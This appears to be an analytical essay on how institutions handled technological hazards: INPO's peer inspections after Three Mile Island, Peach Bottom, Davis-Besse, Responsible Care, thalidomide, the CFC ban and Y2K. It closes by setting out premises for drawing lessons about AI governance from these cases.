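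The critics have less historical support on the form of the agency than they might expect. The Kemeny Commission itself wanted to replace the agency's five-member commission with a single administrator answerable to the president. But it intended this to make the regulator stronger, and it proposed an outside committee to oversee the new agency's work. On radiation, both sides are arguing about effects too small to observe. The estimate of 0.7 deaths from Three Mile Island came from projecting the risks of low doses, and the Kemeny Commission noted that no statistical method could ever detect so few deaths among the 325,000 people nearby who would die of cancer anyway.

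The order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rules, which opponents can still challenge in court. The safety record won't show for a long time whether the looser rules are safe. If each of the 94 American reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown in any year, and looser rules doubled that chance, the probability of getting through ten years without a meltdown would fall only from about 91 percent to 83 percent. A decade without a meltdown would therefore be weak evidence that the changes were safe.

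## Industry self-policing after Three Mile Island

Government rules were only part of the American response to Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission also told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private non-profit body that inspects its members. INPO had a clear problem to address, since before 1979 warnings from one plant often didn't reach others. It has a better reputation than almost any other attempt by an industry to police itself.

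### How INPO works

INPO relies on peer inspection, in which experts from competing firms inspect one firm's operations. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the system in 2011, while looking for a model for the oil industry. The United States then had 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for a single inspection.

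The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and another week or two reviewing its findings. It watched operators at work and in simulator exercises, and examined maintenance, training and how the plant dealt with its own mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists, which fits the Kemeny Commission's complaint that people confused obeying rules with being safe.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

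People who live near a plant can't find out what grade the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave it. Defenders of this secrecy usually argue that staff speak more freely to visitors who won't publish what they hear. But INPO meets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

Utilities also pay less to insure sites with good grades through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that covers damage to its members' own plants. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and none had tried by 2011. Utilities fund INPO according to how many reactors they own. Its 2010 budget of $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor, let INPO pay its inspectors as much as the industry paid its own experts.

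INPO also studies accidents and near misses and sends the lessons to every member, with the plant's name removed. It has since added continuous monitoring. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes a digital platform that lets a utility compare the reactors at one station with each other, and its whole fleet with the rest of the industry.

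### Why the utilities accepted it

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on more than a hundred interviews, explains INPO by the utilities' shared fate. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that a disaster at any plant would badly damage the whole industry. They thought the public would not distinguish careful operators from careless ones, and the government might shut both down or impose expensive new rules on both. Every operator therefore had a stake in the safety of the worst plant in the country.

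Reactor owners also had a financial reason to police one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all American reactors share the cost of a large accident at any one of them. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, calls this a suicide pact, but in 1979 the Act limited the contribution to $5 million per reactor for each accident, so fear of public anger and new regulation was probably a stronger motive.

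Shared fate explains why utilities wanted an inspectorate better than it explains why a poorly run utility would obey it. Each operator benefits when the others spend money on safety, even if it spends nothing itself. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known description of how INPO dealt with a member that resisted.

### Peach Bottom

In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a long letter to a committee of the board of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC with a note that accepted responsibility but claimed the letter raised no new issues of substance (Austin, 1988).

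By Pate's account, INPO first saw performance declining at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant a rating of 5, and Pate told the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". Pate thought the managers reacted defensively. In April 1986 he met them privately after operators had mishandled the reactor's control rods. Operators at other plants had already made similar mistakes, but Peach Bottom had not trained its own operators on them.

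The NRC was also pressing the company and fined it $200,000 in June 1986. INPO inspected again that October, found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

Late that year the company put six General Electric engineers on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to managers, without result, and then went to the NRC. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency learned on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and a week later it ordered the plant to shut down. In later interviews, witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

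The Deepwater Horizon commission wrote that INPO's concerns had prompted the shutdown, but Pate credited the engineers. The commission also wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after getting one. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that the NRC found the sleeping had gone on for at least five months. The sleeping had therefore begun by about the time INPO was raising the plant's grade.

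INPO had much more influence once the plant was closed. The company's recovery plan mostly blamed the operators, while INPO and a panel of executives from other utilities blamed head office. INPO lowered the grade to 5 again. When managers resisted showing INPO their internal investigation, Pate insisted until they gave in. In his letter he called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and noted that apparently nobody at head office had been held accountable for it. He asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC chairman.

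The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019) reports that Austin resigned on 3 February, about three weeks after the letter. The NRC did not let the plant restart until 1989.

For more than two years, INPO's letters, meetings and grades changed little at the utility. They became effective when the company had a closed plant and needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. INPO then helped to remove the utility's leaders, which few private inspectors could do. The episode is often told as a story about peer pressure, but that pressure worked alongside the NRC's power to keep the plant closed.

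### Fewer shutdowns, and a hole in the lid

American reactors ran much more reliably after 1980. By the industry's figures, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. Each shutdown means that something has gone wrong and the plant has to cool the fuel safely. Reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. The Deepwater Horizon commission also reports a sixfold fall in "collective radiation accident rates" since the 1980s, which probably refers to the doses workers received.

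It is difficult to tell how much of this INPO caused, because every American nuclear utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where nearly all firms adopt a programme at once.

In the same years, the NRC stationed inspectors at plants and required better control rooms and operator training. Operators also gained experience as their plants aged. In the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which made an idle reactor more expensive for its owner, and large companies bought plants from small ones. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that these two changes together raised reactors' output by about 10 percent, mostly through fewer and shorter outages.

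Emergency shutdowns fell mostly in the 1980s, before the markets opened, so deregulation can't be the main reason for that decline. Output rose most in the 1990s, when INPO had already existed for a decade. But the timing can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. Even *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby, the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO together.

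A plant can also run reliably without having a low risk of disaster. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that plants had not made, affecting at least 62 plants. The NRC had declared some of these issues resolved as early as 1978. One issue was that debris could block the emergency sump, which collects leaked cooling water so that pumps can send it back to the reactor.

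In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where operators in 1977 had made the mistake later repeated at Three Mile Island, found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The cooling water in such reactors contains boric acid to absorb neutrons. Water had leaked through a cracked nozzle for years, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick. The exposed patch measured about 20 to 30 square inches, and the water behind it was at about 2,150 pounds per square inch, so the lining was withstanding a force of roughly 20 to 30 tonnes.

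The signs had been visible for years, including acid deposits on the lid and rust that clogged air filters. In late 2001 NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant for an inspection, but the agency let the company run it until February. The NRC later estimated that there had been about a 6 in 1,000 chance of the plant's defects damaging the core in the year before the shutdown. The estimate took into account that debris might have blocked the sump.

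INPO had been inspecting Davis-Besse for two decades. The plant's owner had the same insurer and annual meeting as INPO's other members, and like them it stood to suffer from an accident at any plant. A peer team that visits for two weeks and relies largely on what the plant provides can miss a slow problem that managers have learned to live with. The NRC also missed the problem, even though it had inspectors based at the plant. INPO published its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) more than two years after the discovery.

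### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also had a disaster that frightened every company in it. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that the American public did not distinguish between chemical companies and that its opinion of all of them was getting worse. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's American trade association, made its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

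In the 1990s the programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but unlike INPO, it didn't set any level of performance. For example, one code required members to keep reducing waste, and a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices.

| | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| Members | All the nuclear utilities, fewer than 60 | About 180 chemical companies out of well over 1,000 |
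| Who checked them | Teams that included experts from other utilities | The companies themselves |
| Who learned the results | All members' chief executives, the insurer and sometimes the NRC | The trade association |
| Penalties | Higher premiums, risk to insurance cover, referral to the NRC | Expulsion, which the association never used |

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used data on the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was. Large plants tend to emit more than small ones, so they compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

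Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they did not improve faster than non-members. In the simplest analysis they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own earlier record. The evidence that membership slowed improvement is therefore weak. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so an association could sincerely believe that its programme was working.

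King and Lenox blame opportunism. A company with a poor record had the most to gain from the programme's good name, and could benefit from it without doing the work because nobody checked. The association's leaders tried to embarrass slow members at meetings, much as INPO does, but they had only the companies' own reports to go on. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A trade association can also protect its members by improving the industry's image, which may be cheaper than reducing pollution.

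Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical company's accident did more harm to other chemical companies after an industry crisis, and less once the Responsible Care programme existed. The programme may have caused this drop. If so, it made the companies less vulnerable to each other's accidents, and so gave them less reason to police each other.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later criticised the earlier study for using unreliable production data and for not fully accounting for which kinds of company choose to join. They corrected for this and still found no reduction in pollution. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. Another method gave only 0.66 per 100, or about 15 percent on the same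 baseline. On either estimate, the programme may have reduced accidents, which are conspicuous and expensive for the company, without reducing routine pollution.

### When self-policing can work

The contrast suggests five conditions for effective self-policing, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others: few firms, a shared reputation, expert inspectors, real penalties, and a public regulator backing the private body.

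- **Few firms.** Twenty-six chief executives fit in one room and can know whose plant is failing, while 180 companies can hide in the crowd. This is plausible, but neither case tests it separately.
- **A shared reputation.** Both industries had one. It helps to explain why companies set up such bodies, but it can't explain why one worked better than the other.
- **Expert inspectors.** INPO could contradict a company's account of itself, and the chemical association couldn't. But inspection may not be enough. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents.
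- **Real penalties.** Peach Bottom's managers resisted criticism for years and gave way when their jobs and their plant were at stake.
- **A public regulator.** The NRC closed Peach Bottom. Chemical companies had a regulator as well, but it didn't enforce the Responsible Care codes.

The Deepwater Horizon commission adds two failures of self-policing that support the need for a regulator. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, but the agency's chairman ended it as a failure in 2008. Electric utilities had fended off regulation of coal ash with a voluntary plan, and that same year a dam holding the ash collapsed in Tennessee. David Victor, a policy scholar who discusses INPO in KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, goes further, claiming that almost all successful self-regulation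 has happened with a government ready to step in.

Limited competition may also have helped INPO succeed. King and Lenox point out that regulation restricted economic competition between nuclear utilities. Most were local monopolies when INPO began, so a utility could lend its best engineers to a weaker one without helping a rival take its customers. INPO survived the opening of electricity markets in the 1990s, which suggests that an established body can cope with competition, but doesn't show that competitors would have founded one.

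Two cases can't establish which of these conditions are necessary. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and INPO and Responsible Care represent only two. The two programs also had different jobs, since the studies that found Responsible Care ineffective mostly measured pollution, while INPO's admirers point to reliability and safety. The need for penalties and a regulator has the best support, because the managers at Peach Bottom faced the same critics before and after the NRC acted, but changed course only afterwards. The case for keeping the group small is little more than common sense. Even the full list may not be sufficient, since all five conditions were present at Davis-Besse and acid was still left to eat through the reactor lid for years.

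## Hazards dealt with before a disaster

American utilities founded INPO after Three Mile Island, and Congress passed the first steamboat law after the *Moselle* exploded. Histories of safety usually start from disasters like these, so they are a poor place to look for cases where institutions acted sooner. Three well-known examples seem to be the American handling of the drug thalidomide, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and the repair of computers before the year 2000.

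In a pure example of foresight, officials would act on a prediction before anyone had seen the harm, using powers that did not come from an earlier disaster.

### The poisoning behind the 1938 Act

In 1937 a Tennessee drug company, S.E. Massengill, wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous, and the law did not require safety tests. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

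The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, could seize the medicine only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't, so the agency could charge the maker, Massengill, with misbranding. If Massengill had called it a solution, the FDA would have had no legal case. FDA inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons Massengill had made.

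This hazard was technically solvable in 1937 by the definitions used for boilers. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a few simple animal tests would have shown that the mixture was deadly. A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to FDA's *Part II*. After the deaths, Congress strengthened the bill and passed it as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of June 1938, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

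### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. A month later her supervisors gave her an application from the Merrell company to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. They chose it for her because she was new and they expected it to be easy.

Under the 1938 Act, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Kelsey explains in *Autobiographical Reflections* that a reviewer could stop the 60-day clock by writing that the application was incomplete and listing what was missing. The company then had to send more evidence and restart the clock. Kelsey didn't need to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, and she never did. She and two colleagues, a chemist and an animal-testing specialist, kept finding gaps in Merrell's evidence, which included reports from about 30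 doctors, many of them closer to testimonials than to scientific studies.

In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful, possibly permanent nerve damage after taking thalidomide for months. Merrell's representative had also seen the letter but hadn't mentioned it to her. Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of the drug could harm an adult's nerves, nine months might harm an unborn child. Merrell had studied the drug's use only in late pregnancy. The company offered to print a warning on the label but never fully satisfied her demands.

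On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Doctors later established that the drug had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Western Europe. The news surprised Kelsey, who had asked about pregnancy on theoretical grounds and had not been thinking of missing arms or legs. Without her letters, Merrell could have started selling thalidomide before Christmas 1960, about a year before the warning, in a country with more than four million births annually.

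The protection was incomplete. The 1938 Act barely controlled clinical trials. Merrell had sent thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors and told some of them that they need not worry much about keeping records. The FDA had thought 30 or 40 doctors had it. When the agency got the full list in April 1962, it traced about 17 affected children in the United States. In roughly half the cases, the mother had obtained the drug abroad.

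Luck helped as well. The journal with the letter about nerve damage arrived weeks late because of mail delays, but still in time. The FDA was also short of reviewers. Kelsey remembered twelve or thirteen medical officers, several of them part-time, while WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts seven full-time and four part-time. If a reviewer forgot the 60-day limit, the company could sell the drug, and Kelsey had heard that this once happened.

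The scandal ended five or six years of argument in Congress over stronger drug laws. The amendments of October 1962 made companies report to the FDA before testing a drug on people, obtain patients' consent, and prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman, the economist who doubted the value of car safety standards, argued in 1973 that the harm these amendments did by keeping good drugs off the market outweighed the benefit of keeping out bad ones. Even if he was right, he was mainly criticizing the requirement to prove that a drug works. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide with the older requirement to prove safety, which Congress had adopted because of the elixir.

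### The ozone hypothesis and the spray-can ban

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that companies used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. They don't burn, they aren't poisonous, and they hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability was the problem. CFCs last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, and each atom can then destroy ozone repeatedly:

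Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a small amount of CFC can destroy a great deal of ozone.

Congress held hearings before the end of 1974 on whether CFCs could damage the ozone layer, although nobody had yet observed any such damage. A White House task force soon recommended restrictions. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, credits a congressional aide, Radford Byerly, with much of the wording in a 1977 law that pushed regulators to act on ozone despite the scientific uncertainty. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries took similar steps.

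The spray-can ban came closest to pure foresight among these cases, since it rested on a four-year-old hypothesis about damage nobody had seen. It also cost very little, because manufacturers could switch to pump sprays or other propellants. Some, including DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had already dropped CFCs from their own sprays to protect their image.

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed freezing the harder uses, but American industry blocked the plan. In 1982 a report from the National Academy of Sciences suggested that the threat was smaller than scientists had thought, and interest faded.

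In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1970s, a loss that became known as the ozone hole. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country couldn't gain by refusing to join. Scientists firmly attributed the hole to CFCs only in March 1988, six months after the agreement.

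The hole's influence on the treaty is therefore uncertain. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played it down because, at the time of the talks, nobody had proved what caused the hole. Still, the hole must have made the hypothesis harder to dismiss. The American public was not pressing hard for a treaty. Pielke cites a poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which ozone ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems.

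### Which came first, the treaty or the substitutes?

People often say the Montreal Protocol was easy because industry already had substitutes for CFCs. Pielke points out that DuPont identified a leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. The company applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty, and in 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of an opportunity for a "billion-pound market".

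Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, calls this account simply wrong in a reply that Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) prints in full. He says any competent chemist could list a couple of dozen candidate chemicals in 1974, but DuPont concluded in 1979 that each had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs, and would need ten years of research. When the threat of regulation receded, the companies stopped their research within a year. They resumed it in earnest only when the threat returned in 1986, and the important advances came from early 1988.

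Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the two accounts by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes. She found few before 1987 and many more afterwards. To allow for general growth in chemical research, she compared the substitutes with industrial air pollutants that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. On her main estimate, the treaty increased patents by about 400 percent and articles by 500 percent. A method that weighted the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes more closely gave increases of 135 and 180 percent.

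She also found no sign that companies had been hiding a breakthrough. If they had, they would have rushed to patent it once the treaty made it valuable, and patents would have spiked suddenly rather than rising gradually as they did.

The study can't fully separate the treaty's effect from the effects of other events around that time. The rise in patents became statistically significant only in 1989, after scientists had blamed CFCs for the ozone hole and DuPont had announced that it would stop making them. Dugoua found a similar rise for substitutes that weren't used in consumer products, which counts against pressure from shoppers as the cause. But this finding doesn't rule out that companies were responding to the new science and expecting stricter rules.

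Much of the dispute is about what counts as a substitute. Companies knew of candidate molecules, but in 1987 they didn't know how to produce most of them cheaply, whether they were toxic, or how to redesign refrigerators to use them. Some reductions were easy because users could recycle CFCs or waste less of them, so governments could agree to a 50 percent cut without knowing how industry would get to zero. Governments tightened the treaty into a complete phase-out in 1990 and 1992, as substitutes improved. Parson seems to be right about the difficult uses, and the popular account is right about sprays and the first reductions.

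### The Collingridge dilemma

The ozone case fits a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. In 1974 hardly anyone could say how much ozone CFCs would destroy. By 1985 scientists could measure the loss, but the world's refrigerators, air conditioners and microchip factories depended on CFCs.

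American drug law deals with the dilemma by making the company produce the information while the regulator still has leverage. Before approval, Kelsey could delay thalidomide with a letter. She noted that withdrawing a drug after approval was "quite a tedious procedure", so it made sense to settle every known problem first. But this works only for harms that show up in tests. If nobody had thought to ask about pregnancy, a longer review might have found nothing.

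The Montreal Protocol dealt with Collingridge's dilemma by starting small and leaving room to revise. Collingridge favoured decisions that people could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong. The early ban on CFCs in spray cans was one, because companies could have gone back to CFCs if the hypothesis that they damage ozone had failed. Nobody could easily reverse the release of CFCs, because they stay in the air for decades. Although countries have phased out almost all CFC production, scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover fully until the second half of this century.

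### The year-2000 problem

By the late 1990s most of the world's large computer systems had aged and lost the flexibility Collingridge wanted. Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s had stored years as two digits because memory was expensive. They expected owners to replace the programs long before 2000, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Many owners didn't replace them, and on 1 January 2000 a program calculating the age of someone born in 1935 would subtract 35 from 00 and get minus 35.

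Programmers knew how to repair this. They could expand every year to four digits, or use a cheaper method called windowing, in which the program reads, say, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. Finding all the dates was difficult, since a large bank had millions of lines of code. The federal government began coordinated work in 1995 and was still working in mid-1999, when the budget for it had grown from under $3 billion to about $8.5 billion.

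Estimates of total Y2K spending vary widely. These estimates come from *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, and *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), a USINFO interview with John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House effort.

| Source of estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | $100 billion | None given |
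| Koskinen | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner Group | $150–225 billion | None given |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | None given | $500 billion |

Koskinen assumed that the United States accounted for about half of the world's spending. All the figures also include equipment that companies would have bought within a few years anyway, so the repairs themselves cost less than the totals.

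Very little went wrong. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and an American spy satellite worked poorly for a while. The committee knew of hundreds of faults but no serious disruption.

### The prevention paradox

People soon asked whether the danger had been real. This is the prevention paradox, as people now commonly use the term: a successful precaution looks unnecessary afterwards, because the harm it prevented is invisible. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the phrase in 1981 for something else, the fact that a measure which greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it. Seat belts are an example.)

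A quiet New Year in a country that had repaired its computers was only weak evidence that the Y2K bug had been harmless. Suppose someone thought beforehand that the bug had a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, and that repairs had an 80 percent chance of preventing trouble if it was. A harmless bug would cause no trouble with or without repairs. After a quiet New Year, the probability that the bug had been dangerous would fall only from 50 to 44 percent. Suppose also that in an equally computerised country that made no repairs, a dangerous bug had only a 10 percent chance of causing no trouble. A quiet New Year there would, by itself, lower the probability from 50 to 9 percent.

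The best evidence therefore comes from places that did little, and it favours the sceptics. In September 1999 the Senate committee was worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy (Los Angeles Times, *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*), but none of the three had serious failures. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), a review by an Australian economist, concludes that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* quotes an analysis in which Quiggin argued that English-speaking countries had too quickly dismissed "fix on failure", which meant repairing critical systems in advance and other faults as they appeared.

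Koskinen and the committee had several replies:

- Many of the countries that spent less also depended less on computers. Power and telephone systems in much of the world still ran on analogue controls.
- Late starters could copy what others had learned. Engineers had spent about a year testing lifts (elevators) before finding that they were safe, so nobody else had to.
- Some countries turned their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the repair.
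- Governments and companies had no reason to admit to faults. The committee found 32 countries that reported none to an official website, although reliable news services had described faults there.

These replies are more convincing for Russia than for Italy and Spain, which were rich and had modern banks. The committee argued that the United States was far more computerised than either, but it didn't measure how much difference that made. The United States was also repairing some things that weren't broken. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into machinery to fail. By the end of 1999, tests suggested that only 0.001 percent would.

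The case for the largest repairs is much stronger. Los Angeles County checked thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60 percent would have stopped working without repairs. A bank can't wait for programs to fail before fixing them if most fail on the same morning and checking the code takes years. The American spending came to about 1 percent of one year's national output, so it would have been worthwhile if it removed, say, a one in ten chance of losing a tenth of a year's output. That seems plausible for the financial system as a whole, but it doesn't justify every dollar. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste?* found that no government or academic body had properly investigated how well people spent the money.

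The prevention paradox, in which a successful precaution looks unnecessary because no disaster followed, can also be used to excuse waste, since anyone who sells a useless precaution can point to the absence of disaster. There is less doubt about the value of keeping thalidomide off the market, because a similar population in Germany took the drug and can be used for comparison.

### What the three cases had in common

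Each case had some advantages that made action easier, but only the deadline or visible signal was clearly present in all of them.

| | Thalidomide | CFCs | Year 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing legal power | The 1938 Act | American law, but no binding international limits before 1987 | Mainly in finance |
| Measurable danger | Nerve damage in adults, but not yet harm to unborn children | Ozone loss, from 1985 | Tests with later dates |
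| Deadline or signal | 60 days for each review | The ozone hole | 1 January 2000 |
| Affordable substitute | Other sleeping pills | Pump sprays at first, most others later | Windowing or new software |

Legal power mattered most for thalidomide, where one official could stop a large company without consulting Congress, and least for the year-2000 problem. The Senate committee wrote that there was too little time for government regulation of the repairs, except in industries like finance that were already closely regulated. Congress instead limited the liability of companies that shared information in good faith. Most organisations repaired their computers because they would have suffered first if the computers failed. CFC producers had no such incentive, since the damage from their products fell on everyone.

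None of the affordable substitutes was perfect. Merrell argued that thalidomide was safer than barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, because patients could rarely kill themselves with it. Kelsey saw some merit in this argument but didn't think it outweighed the unknowns about the drug.

All three cases are imperfect examples of pure foresight. Kelsey had her power because of the deaths of 1937, and harm to children in other countries proved her right. The Montreal Protocol was signed two years after scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer. The year-2000 problem had a deadline that nobody could dispute or postpone, and no industry had much to gain from leaving it unfixed.

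The spray-can ban and the Montreal Protocol show that institutions can act before mass death, since nobody could point to a single person whom ozone loss had killed. Both are consistent with a narrower claim, that governments rarely impose expensive limits on an unwilling industry until there is visible damage somewhere. The spray-can ban was cheap, and the expensive limits on CFCs came after the discovery of the ozone hole.

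Three cases can't show how common early action is, and the prevention paradox suggests that historians will tend to miss such action. Kelsey became famous because thalidomide was on sale in more than 20 other countries. If Merrell had applied in the United States first and given up, she would have prevented just as many American injuries but probably remained unknown.

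## What the record supports about institutions

The argument from these older hazards to AI has four premises, and the people who make it seldom set them out.

1. In these cases, somebody had a workable fix before much of the harm occurred.
2. Identifiable conditions in the institutions, such as the power to refuse a licence, decided whether people used the fix.
3. A middle-difficulty AI problem resembles these hazards in the respects that matter.
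4. The institutions around AI have some of those conditions and lack others.

If all four premises are true, we can infer something about how well AI's institutions will perform. Premises 3 and 4 depend on facts about AI, so the older cases can test only premises 1 and 2. They support both, but in a weaker form than the argument usually relies on.

### How long each fix took

A whole industry has no single date on which it became safe, so each row below follows one fix.

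| Case | Fix available | Required | Nearly universal | What triggered the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1836, or about 1850 | 1852, after a weak Act in 1838 | 1850s on passenger boats, with patchy enforcement | The *Moselle* explosion, then a run of others |
| Cars (seat belts) | 1959 | 1968 in new cars, from 1984 for wearing them | About 2016 | A book and Senate hearings, then a bargain over air bags |
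| Aircraft certification (737 MAX) | Before 2017 | 2020 | As each aircraft returned to service | Two crashes |
| Aircraft collision warning (TCAS) | About 1981 | 1987 | 1993 on larger airliners | The Cerritos collision |
| Train control | Between 1970 and the early 2000s | 2008 | 2020 | The Chatsworth collision |
| Reactors (Chernobyl's control rods) | 1983 | 1986 | Early 1990s | The Chernobyl explosion |

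The gap between having a fix and requiring it ranges from two or three years to 38, depending partly on which dates one accepts. The 1970 date for train control especially favors the critics. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Railroads Successfully Implement Positive Train Control Technology Two Days Before Extended Deadline* reports that the NTSB asked the railway regulator that year to study whether automatic control was feasible, rather than recommending a working device.

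Delays also continued after a fix was required. The deadline for collision warning slipped by two years, and the deadline for train control slipped by up to five. The seat belt rule came after nine years, and another 48 passed before nine in ten people wore belts.

These lags depend heavily on which fix each row tracks. If the reactor row tracked the instructions that Three Mile Island's operators needed, the gap would be about a year. If the car row tracked air bags, most of the delay would come before the rule instead of after it.

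### Did anyone have the fix in time?

By the definition used for boilers, three other hazards were solvable, with seat belts in cars, a second sensor on the 737 MAX, and an instruction to keep more rods in Chernobyl's core. Boilers themselves meet the definition from 1836 or 1850. Collision warning meets it only from about 1981, and train control probably doesn't meet it because of its cost. Premise 1 is therefore true of four cases, true of part of the collision warning case, and doubtful for train control.

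One objection is that all of these judgments come from people who know how events turned out. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Telling students that a particular outcome had occurred made them rate it as more likely, even when it hadn't occurred. Asking people to ignore what they knew didn't remove the effect.

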